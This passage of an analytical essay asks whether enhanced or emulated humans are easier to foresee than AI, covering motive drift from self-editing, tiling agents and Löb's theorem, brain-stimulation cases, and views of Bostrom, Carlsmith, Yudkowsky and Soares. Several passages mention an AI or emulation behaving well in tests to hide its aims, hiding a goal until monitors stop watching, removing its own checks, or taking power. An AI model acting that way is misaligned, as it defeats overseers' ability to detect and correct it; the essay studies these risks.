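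She may also misjudge what an edit will do. *Preference stability* concedes that a less advanced mind may want to improve itself without changing its goals, but not know which changes would do that. Suppose the woman's father dies after she has become an emulation, and she removes her grief. If the same process in her mind produces both grief and the fear of losing someone, the edit removes both. Before the edit, she rang her mother every evening because the thought of her alone in the house made her uneasy. Afterwards, she sleeps well and gets a lot done. She still says that she loves her mother, and she means it, but the thought of losing her no longer hurts. She starts to ring once a week, and later only at Christmas. She doesn't notice the change, because she has removed the feeling that would have alerted her to it.

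Her old friend might have predicted that she would want to get rid of the pain, but not that her mother would end up neglected. Brain enhancement could cause similar damage by accident, but this woman chose the edit herself, for an understandable reason.

Something a little like this happened to Adrian, a patient described in *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people who had brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He estimates he lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions, and feels he has become the person he would have been if he had not fallen ill at 13. His wife is glad he suffers less, but told the researchers, "This is not the man I married". He talks to strangers in shops, misses the signs that he is annoying people, and tells friends about the latest research on brain stimulation without asking about their lives. This may be partly lack of social practice, since he fell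 ill so young. But when the couple tried other settings, the compulsions came straight back, so with such a crude control they couldn't keep the relief without the change in how he behaves around people.

Neither Adrian's approval nor his wife's disapproval shows whether his earlier self would have approved. Someone who wants to predict how a friend will behave after she edits her motives would do better to ask her before the edit which changes she would count as going wrong, and write down her answer.

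### Approving a mind you can't predict

The edits so far leave the person about as intelligent as before. If she is planning an edit that would make her more intelligent, she is in the same position as the friend trying to predict her. Arbital points out that anyone who approves a smarter successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls reasoning about a smarter mind under this restriction *Vingean reflection*.

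A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know in advance what she will think of, because if she did, she wouldn't need the extra time. But she has a general belief that her further thoughts will be aimed at winning. As LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* notes, she wouldn't bother thinking longer if she expected them to be aimed at losing. Deep Blue's programmers relied on the same sort of belief about their machine, and Arbital's *Vingean reflection* says they based it on how the machine searched for moves.

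The woman has some advantages over her friend. She knows her motives from the inside, she chooses the edit, and if she is an emulation she can try it on a copy first. But if she edits herself, her edited mind will be judging whether the edit went well.

### What theorists tried to prove

Some researchers have tried to find out when a mind would be justified in trusting its successors. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2015) presented it as a way to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable. The researchers call these agents *tiling agents* because each one passes its pattern on to the next, like identical tiles across a floor.

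1. An agent does something only if it can prove that doing it is safe.
2. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be.
3. So it argues in general terms. The successor will do only what it has proved to be safe, and whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does will be safe.

The plan fails because the original agent can't prove that whatever its successor proves is true. The successor uses the same methods of proof, so the original would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out for any consistent system of proof that can handle basic arithmetic. He showed that if such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", it can already prove the statement.

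An agent that had proved all its own proofs reliable could prove anything, so its proofs would be worthless. For example, it would have proved that if it can prove the statement "Gandhi's pill is harmless", then the pill is harmless. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that the pill is harmless. It could prove in the same way that the pill is deadly.

The original agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor slightly weaker methods of proof, which it *can* show to be reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor weaker methods still, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

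Researchers have found other ways around parts of the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid this. *Working through a small tiling result* handles a simple case by having a program prove that a proof of safety will exist later, instead of proving safety directly, but describes the method as probably brittle.

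People don't demand proof before they trust themselves, so probabilities are a more natural way to model their reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value would keep its own properties even when it could change them.

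One of their conditions, according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, is that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real mind does, and assuming it removes most of the difficulty Vinge's Principle describes, since a successor could not be smarter just by thinking further. The paper tries to relax the conditions, and finds that any error in the agent's trust in its future choices carries over in full to its judgment of whether to edit itself. If a woman could misjudge how well she will choose later by up to 5 points on her own scale of value, an edit she doesn't need could look up to 5 points better than leaving herself alone. The problem goes away only if the error shrinks towards zero as she learns.

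Abram Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, that he knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts who was still working on it. He thought the results were a long way from offering much practical advice. One of his aims is to cover agents who are unsure of their own values, which would bring the theory closer to humans.

The lack of a theorem is not evidence that a self-editing person would lose her motives. People trust their future selves whenever they go to university or sleep on a decision, and that trust is usually justified, but these are small changes to a familiar kind of brain.

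### A thousand small edits

Making many edits can be dangerous even if each one is very likely to be harmless. Suppose each edit has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving her compassion intact, and the edits are independent. The chance that her compassion survives 1,000 edits is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

| Chance that one edit leaves the motive intact | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
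|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An emulation running a thousand times faster than normal, who edited her motives once a week by her own clock, would make a thousand edits in one week of ours.

The edits might not be independent. If one faulty technique caused most of the damage, people who never used it would do much better than the table suggests, and people who used it every week would do much worse.

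Suppose she examines herself after every edit and reverses 95 per cent of the damaging ones. The chance that an edit does lasting harm then falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the chance that her compassion survives all 1,000 edits rises from 37 to 95 per cent.

That calculation assumes that damage is sudden and that she either notices it or misses it, but damage could also be gradual. If every edit weakened her compassion by 0.1 per cent, it would have 37 per cent of its original strength after 1,000 edits. She would never see a difference worth reversing if she compared herself only with the version before the latest edit, but comparing herself with the original would show a drop of more than 5 per cent after 52 edits.

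*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes how this could happen to someone who knows exactly what each step does. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity. At first, he is willing to take five such pills but no more. After five, he is only 95 per cent as reluctant as he was originally, and he is now comfortable with going down to 90. Each change also affects how he judges the next one, so at 90 per cent he is comfortable with 85, and so on until he is a murderer.

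The essay suggests that the original Gandhi commit himself in advance. He could give his most valued possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. An emulation has a better option because she can save a copy of her original self. A reader of the online essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests keeping an earlier version that can examine the later one and undo the changes.

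The saved version hasn't drifted, but it hasn't become any smarter. After enough edits it would be judging a mind whose reasons it couldn't follow, and it might mistake a real improvement for damage, or the reverse. The same reader proposes a chain in which a very old version advises a more recent one that can still reverse the changes. This works much better if the newest version is honest about what it has become. If it isn't, more checks may not help. If the checks were independent, a checker with an 80 per cent chance of noticing a missing motive would miss it three times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. But a skilled liar could fool the checker every time.

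The reader also thinks some version of the person must be able to change the rules for checking, or those rules will eventually become a formality. That is sensible, since the original will have made mistakes. But a version that has drifted could then remove the checks.

### The woman with the electrode

One patient gained something close to direct control of her own reward system. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations and began to use it compulsively.

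Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes an account of how, at worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and personal hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

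The begging suggests that she still cared about the rest of her life. She had motives to stop, but they outweighed the urge to continue only for short periods. In the argument for preserving goals, a mind weighs up a change and then decides. This woman had a dial in her hand all day, so she could turn it up whenever one motive briefly outweighed the others.

Omohundro thought that a machine's vulnerability to this depends on its exact goal. If a chess robot keeps a count of its wins and its goal is to maximize that count, it can change the number without playing, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win real games. People seem to be a mixture of the two. The woman presumably wanted her family to be well, not merely to feel as if they were, but feelings of reward also drive much of what people do from minute to minute.

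Laboratory animals behave similarly. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that endured electric shocks to reach a lever that stimulated part of their brains, and some pressed it for 24 hours or more until they collapsed. But *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 study of two patients, found that people also press frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

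This is one extreme case, and the woman never chose to have the control. It is therefore better evidence of what can happen once someone has access to her own rewards than of whether a well-informed person would seek that access. An emulation who had read about the case might lock that part of her mind before she edited anything else, just as Gandhi refuses the pill. A milder example suggests she should do this early. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had become unusually energetic and high-spirited for about two days after doctors changed their stimulator settings. Most of the seven enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer.

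### Would better introspection keep motives stable?

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful, and claims that "value stability scales with introspection". People can observe their own motives, so they have some control over how those motives change. Few try to use this control, and fewer know much about how the brain produces rewards. A more intelligent person who was more aware of her feelings and knew more neuroscience might notice a motive starting to shift and correct it. The essay adds the condition that brain implants should frequently pass their results back through ordinary brain activity, so that she can still notice what she is thinking.

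Depression shows how self-editing could preserve a motive. People with depression may say they want to enjoy what they used to enjoy but can't make themselves. Someone who could adjust her own brain might get that enjoyment back. She might also restore an affection that was fading after 30 years of marriage, which an ordinary person can only try to do indirectly.

But noticing that a motive has weakened doesn't make you want it back. The woman with the electrode evidently understood her problem well enough to ask for help, but then demanded the stimulator again. Introspection protects a motive only while a person has other motives strong enough to make them act on what they notice.

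The essay also uses her as an example of a trap that a self-editing mind might fall into. It argues that most such traps are debilitating and so less dangerous to everyone else, since someone who spends all day turning a dial won't seize power. It notes that other changes, such as a loss of sympathy for outsiders, would leave a person as capable as ever. To reduce that risk, the essay suggests choosing people with long careers of helping others and enhancing several of them together, but it acknowledges that it has no tools for traps that nobody has predicted.

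It also uses "value stability" in an unusual sense, to mean roughly a tendency to use great power to secure a long period in which humanity can work out what it wants, with as little interference as possible. A person could be stable in that sense and still lose many of the motives her friends knew.

The reader who proposed the chain of earlier versions doubts that kindness would survive in a form we would welcome. As a kind person became more capable, her kindness might turn into a sort of utilitarianism, and under nearly every sort it would be right to use the matter in our bodies for something better. The essay's author replied that a mind that grew out of kindness probably wouldn't do this, because killing people isn't kind to them. The two may be thinking of different motives: affection for particular people and concern for welfare in general. People with these motives may be hard to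 tell apart by their good deeds, like the two kinds of utilitarian who could fund the same hospital for 30 years.

This reader also doubts that any formula exists for becoming more capable while staying the same sort of person, and thinks one has to keep thinking carefully about each step. The author is about 95 per cent confident that a sound mathematical theory of Vingean reflection exists, but gives perhaps a 10 per cent chance that anyone will find it before superhuman minds arrive.

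The reader would trust people more if they had kept promises that were difficult and required sacrifice, without expecting a reward. Such a record seems a better guide than general kindness, because a promise to particular people leaves less room for reinterpretation. A forecaster can also check the record before the person changes anything about herself. But she will have built it when she couldn't delete the wish to keep her word.

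## Are enhanced and emulated humans easier to foresee than artificial minds?

Enhanced and emulated humans are easier to foresee in some ways, but the advantage shrinks the more we change them. The argument from familiarity only requires that we can predict such people better than we can predict artificial minds of the same ability, even if we can't predict them well.

Vinge's Principle applies equally to artificial minds and to enhanced or emulated humans, so we will fail to predict many of their actions. Our familiarity with humans might still give us a better idea of what an enhanced or emulated person wants and how she is likely to go wrong.

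### A step or two beyond Einstein

The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. They want the world to shut down that work, and they think the most promising next step is to make people smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way AIs don't, because the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as the rest of us.

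They assume that an enhanced person would have essentially the same kind of brain and the same emotions as before. They think a modest increase in intelligence, to one or two steps beyond scientists such as Einstein and John von Neumann, probably wouldn't make her motives very different from ours or hard for us to understand. But they see an enormous gap between us and even an AI that has learned to sound human. Stopping at a modest increase would limit the side effects that Yudkowsky warned about in 2009, but not rule them out.

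Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that such people might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting success from clever ideas that won't work. Given years or decades, they might then work out how to build a safe AI. This prediction about how they would think seems less secure than the one about their motives. Einstein was about as able as anyone has been, yet he spent his last 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

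Yudkowsky and Soares don't think good motives are enough. They want to start with people who are visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and have them work in a well-designed institution. Even then, they say it is entirely reasonable to worry that the group might seize power. Starting with visibly altruistic people is also hard to combine with choosing or editing embryos, which looks like the most practical method of enhancement, because nobody could judge the person's character for about 20 years. Adults can be judged by their record, but we have much weaker methods of enhancing them.

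Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, makes a related forecast in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Hardly any AI developers want everybody to die, so if they were smarter, more of them should see the danger and stop. An ordinary motive and better beliefs would together produce a new goal. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels close, and that understanding a danger makes it feel closer. For example, you can't see a virus on a needle, but you pull your arm away if you know the needle has just been in someone with HIV.

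Many very intelligent people already work on AI, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges, so unenhanced intelligence evidently isn't enough. Benson-Tilsen also gives reasons why amplified people might be hard to predict. Nobody understands the extremes of human ability well, so these people might share some strong tendency that we couldn't identify beforehand. Those who choose an unproven enhancement might be unusually willing to break rules. And a higher IQ might not make people wiser, which could be like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

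The two proposals differ most over who would be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the technology would be open to everyone, because restricting it to good people looks unworkable and ethically problematic. If so, the chosen altruists would soon be a small minority of enhanced people, and forecasters would have to consider the full range of human motives.

### Bostrom's hopes and doubts about emulation

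People have had similar hopes for emulations. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulating brains first would be a safer way to reach advanced AI. Salamon suggests we could use what we know about human psychology to decide whom to emulate and to design institutions that give emulations good reasons to cooperate.

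Nick Bostrom was more doubtful in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he considered three possible advantages of emulations arriving before other kinds of advanced AI: we understand the performance of human brains better than that of an AI, emulations would inherit human values, and they might take longer to pull far ahead of us, leaving us more time to react.

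He had doubts about all three. We know a lot about how people normally perform, but much less about how a modified emulation would. Engineers could also design an AI to be easy to understand, which nobody did for the brain. Copying someone's values might require a more accurate emulation than copying her skills, so the first emulations good enough to sell might have the original person's skills but not her values. He also saw no clear reason to expect a slower advance.

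Even a perfect copy might not be good news, because people are often not very nice, and a perfect copy of a treacherous person would be treacherous too. Bostrom comments, in a passage that Betts reproduces in *brain emulation*, a collection of book extracts, that "depending on one's views on human nature, this might or might not be reassuring". Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal to existing people and humane.

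One member of the reading group suggested learning from elephants, which are very intelligent but don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds, if not thousands, of people a year. The first member wanted a gentler starting point than a human, but we would probably be even worse at predicting an enhanced elephant than an enhanced human.

Bostrom also worried that research on emulation might instead produce *neuromorphic AI*, which imitates some of the brain's organisation without accurately reproducing anyone's brain. Eth notes that Bostrom ranked this less safe than emulation or an AI built from scratch. Neuromorphic AI would be especially hard to foresee because there would be no original person whose past we could study, and it might not have been designed to be understandable.

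Bostrom thought that emulation would probably reduce the danger when machines first reached human intelligence. But people or emulations might later build a more powerful AI, and he was unsure whether emulation followed by AI would be safer than going straight to AI.

### Foreseeable but dangerous

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that human values don't guarantee that an emulation is safe, since Stalin had human desires too. Wanting good things for yourself is different from wanting other people to get what they want, and Dearnaley remarks that the second is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love. We could trust a mind with superhuman power only if it were entirely unselfish, and even very good parents aren't entirely unselfish.

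Dearnaley therefore thinks making an emulation safe would be harder than making an AI safe. Engineers would have to remove the selfishness from a human mind, and then somebody would have to persuade every emulated person to accept the treatment. Emulations would also endanger one another. Someone who had raised their IQ to 1,000 would be in serious trouble if a person with Stalin's morals had reached 10,000. Dearnaley considers disaster more likely with emulation but no safe AI than with AI but no emulation.

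Much of this argument depends on our familiarity with human motives. Dearnaley is confident that an emulated dictator wouldn't be content with a virtual palace and virtual servants, because dictators also want real power, the admiration of their peers and palaces for their relatives. They hardly ever retire, since they have made too many enemies to do so safely. It would be difficult to make such a detailed forecast about a machine with unfamiliar motives. Dearnaley gives good reason not to assume that human-derived minds are safe, but also shows that we know some of the faults to look for.

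Knowing about a fault doesn't help much if nobody can control it. Police and courts can usually deal with selfish people of ordinary ability, but Dearnaley thinks that controlling enhanced emulations would take a legal system run by an even smarter AI. One reader replied that engineers would have full access to an emulated brain and could use existing neuroscience to monitor and edit it. The result might be safer than an artificial network they understood less well. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a human mind. Such treatment would also make the emulation less familiar, because we have little idea how an edited person would behave in captivity.

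Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, looked for predictable features of the technology that could make it catastrophic. Their main conclusions concern the circumstances in which emulation arrives, not the motives of the people emulated. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would then be more gradual. They also think a lot depends on computer security, because emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

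Suppose thieves steal an emulated copy of a kind and cautious nurse and run it. Her friend may be right that the copy is still kind and cautious, but what it does next will depend largely on the thieves, whom the friend has never met.

### Could strange motives be reliable enough?

The comparison also depends on how foreseeable artificial minds are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives, so the world they most want would be worthless to us. A superintelligent AI could then take over and create that world.

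Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. In the essay he accepts that an AI's motives may be very strange, but he thinks they could still be reliable enough for some purposes. Even a small error in an AI's goals might be disastrous if we let it reshape the world to suit them. But if we want it to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, its motives only have to produce acceptable behaviour in the situations it actually meets.

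He compares this to two tasks, picking out the photographs that contain a cat and creating the most catlike image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can do the first task reliably, even with photographs unlike those it learned from. The second task is more likely to expose the difference between its concept and ours, because the program looks for whatever fits its concept best.

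Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two produce the same behaviour during training but differ in some other cases. Suppose a schmonest machine deceives people only in rhyming verse. This is a bizarre motive, but if nobody asks the machine for verse, it will be as truthful as an honest one. Honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and we usually still trust them.

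In practice, we probably wouldn't know that verse was the exception. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and he is very worried that an AI might behave well in tests to hide its aims. An AI that refuses to lie might also find a way to take power without lying. Carlsmith calls AIs with alien motives "extremely scary" and hopes people will use moderately capable ones to help find a safer method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

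We can predict a mind in at least two ways. We can understand its reasons, as we do with a friend, or watch what it does in many similar situations. Understanding a friend's reasons lets us make rough predictions about situations she has never been in. Testing can give much more precise predictions, but only about situations like the ones we tested. We can't run thousands of identical trials on an enhanced biological person, as we can on an AI. With an emulation we could use both methods, at least until she changed so much that we no longer understood her reasons.

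Bostrom also thought that artificial minds could be easier to predict than enhanced or emulated humans in some ways and harder in others. An artificial mind might have simple motives that its designers had written down. But it might lack fear, pride and remorse, which help us predict people, and small changes to its design might cause large jumps in ability.

People are also becoming more familiar with AI. Saad (2025) contrasts AI's impressive progress with the modest progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain. By the time anyone runs such an emulation, people may have spent most of their lives working with AIs. That experience will be less useful if each new AI has very different motives from the last, but the first emulations will have no track record.

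Carlsmith's distinction between tasks also helps us predict people. It is easier to judge whether an enhanced woman would refuse to seize power than to predict what she would do with unlimited power. Her record of keeping difficult promises might help us judge whether she would refuse.

### When familiarity misleads

According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an accurate emulation of a human would have mostly the right values, but she would be in an extreme position, very powerful and cut off from humanity. An inaccurate emulation could be worse. If engineers used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of her brain, the emulation might behave just like her for 30 seconds, then gradually diverge as it learned from experience in ways no human does.

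Suppose the engineers hold 10,000 conversations with this emulation, each lasting 30 seconds, and restore it to its saved state after each one. They would have 83 hours of convincing conversation but no evidence about how it behaves after the first 30 seconds. To find out, they would have to let a copy run for months and compare how it changed with how the original person did. If scanning her brain had killed her, they couldn't make that comparison.

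Her family might be convinced much sooner, because the emulation would have her voice and memories and would ask about the dog. People might therefore supervise it less carefully than they would a machine.

Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of developing a dangerous goal. Its operators are wary of it and would notice such a goal 80 per cent of the time, which leaves a 2 per cent chance that it develops one unnoticed. An emulation has only a 5 per cent chance of developing a dangerous goal, but her operators like her and would notice it only 40 per cent of the time. That leaves a 3 per cent chance, so the emulation is the greater risk. If her operators watched her as carefully as the AI's operators watch it, the chance would fall to 1 per cent.

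People can also trust an AI too much because it talks like a person, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI trained to sound friendly will be friendly. But we would have better reasons to trust an emulation, so misplaced trust in one might be harder to notice.

Bostrom suggested a way to use familiarity more carefully. The operators would enhance a few emulations at a time, and a panel of emulations without that enhancement would study the effects. The operators would enhance the others only if the panel was satisfied. The panel would be only slightly less able than the minds it was judging, but it would have developed its tests on minds no more able than its own members, and those tests might not work on more able ones. An enhanced emulation might also hide a new goal until the panel stopped watching. Bostrom therefore thought that the checks should continue through many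 rounds of enhancement.

### Four kinds of human-derived mind

How familiar these minds would be depends on what has been done to them. The table compares four cases with an artificial mind of similar ability, assuming that each emulation starts as an accurate copy.

| | Motives | Goals | Strategies | What an artificial mind offers instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30 to 50 extra IQ points** | Probably within the usual human range, depending on the method | Mostly recognisable, though better beliefs will change some | Often surprising, but she can explain many of them | Thousands of trials before anyone relies on it, though its motives may be stranger |
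| **Sped-up emulation** | The original person's at first, but they may drift within weeks of our time | Recognisable at first | Understandable one step at a time, but too many steps to follow | The same speed, without necessarily needing company |
| **Much-copied emulation** | The same in every copy at first | Unclear when they depend on "me" or "mine" | Unfamiliar, because nobody has had copies of themselves before | Equally easy copying, with no earlier life or property for the copies to argue over |
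| **Heavily self-edited emulation** | Uncertain, unless she protected them before she started | Uncertain, because her motives are | Very hard to predict, and her old habits may not help | Developers who may be able to control and record every change |

The argument from familiarity is strongest for the person with 30 to 50 extra IQ points, but it depends on where she starts. If she has an IQ of 100, she will end up between 130 and 150. About one person in 44 scores at least 130, and about one in 2,300 scores at least 150, so we know plenty of people like her. If she starts at 145, she will end up between 175 and 195. Only about one person in 3.5 million would reach 175 without enhancement, and about one in eight billion would reach 195. Yudkowsky and Soares want people more able than Einstein, so they need the second sort of person, and we know much less about such people.

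Familiarity is a good guide to a sped-up emulation at first, but it may soon go out of date. An AI could work just as fast, and its designers might be able to leave out the human needs that make isolation hard to bear. But we have some idea what years of loneliness do to a person, so we would at least know what to look for in the emulation.

Because an emulated person can be copied, forecasters can run her repeatedly. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, the blogger jefftk suggests saving her at her most creative and giving that version different information each time. Forecasters could do the same with an AI, but they would have a better chance of understanding the emulation's reasons. They still might not be able to tell from her life before emulation how she regards her other copies.

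Familiarity helps least with an emulation who has heavily edited herself. If she has kept a record of every edit and protected the motives her friends knew, her friends may still be able to predict much of what she does. Otherwise, an AI might be easier to predict if its developers controlled its training and tested each version, even though it was never human.
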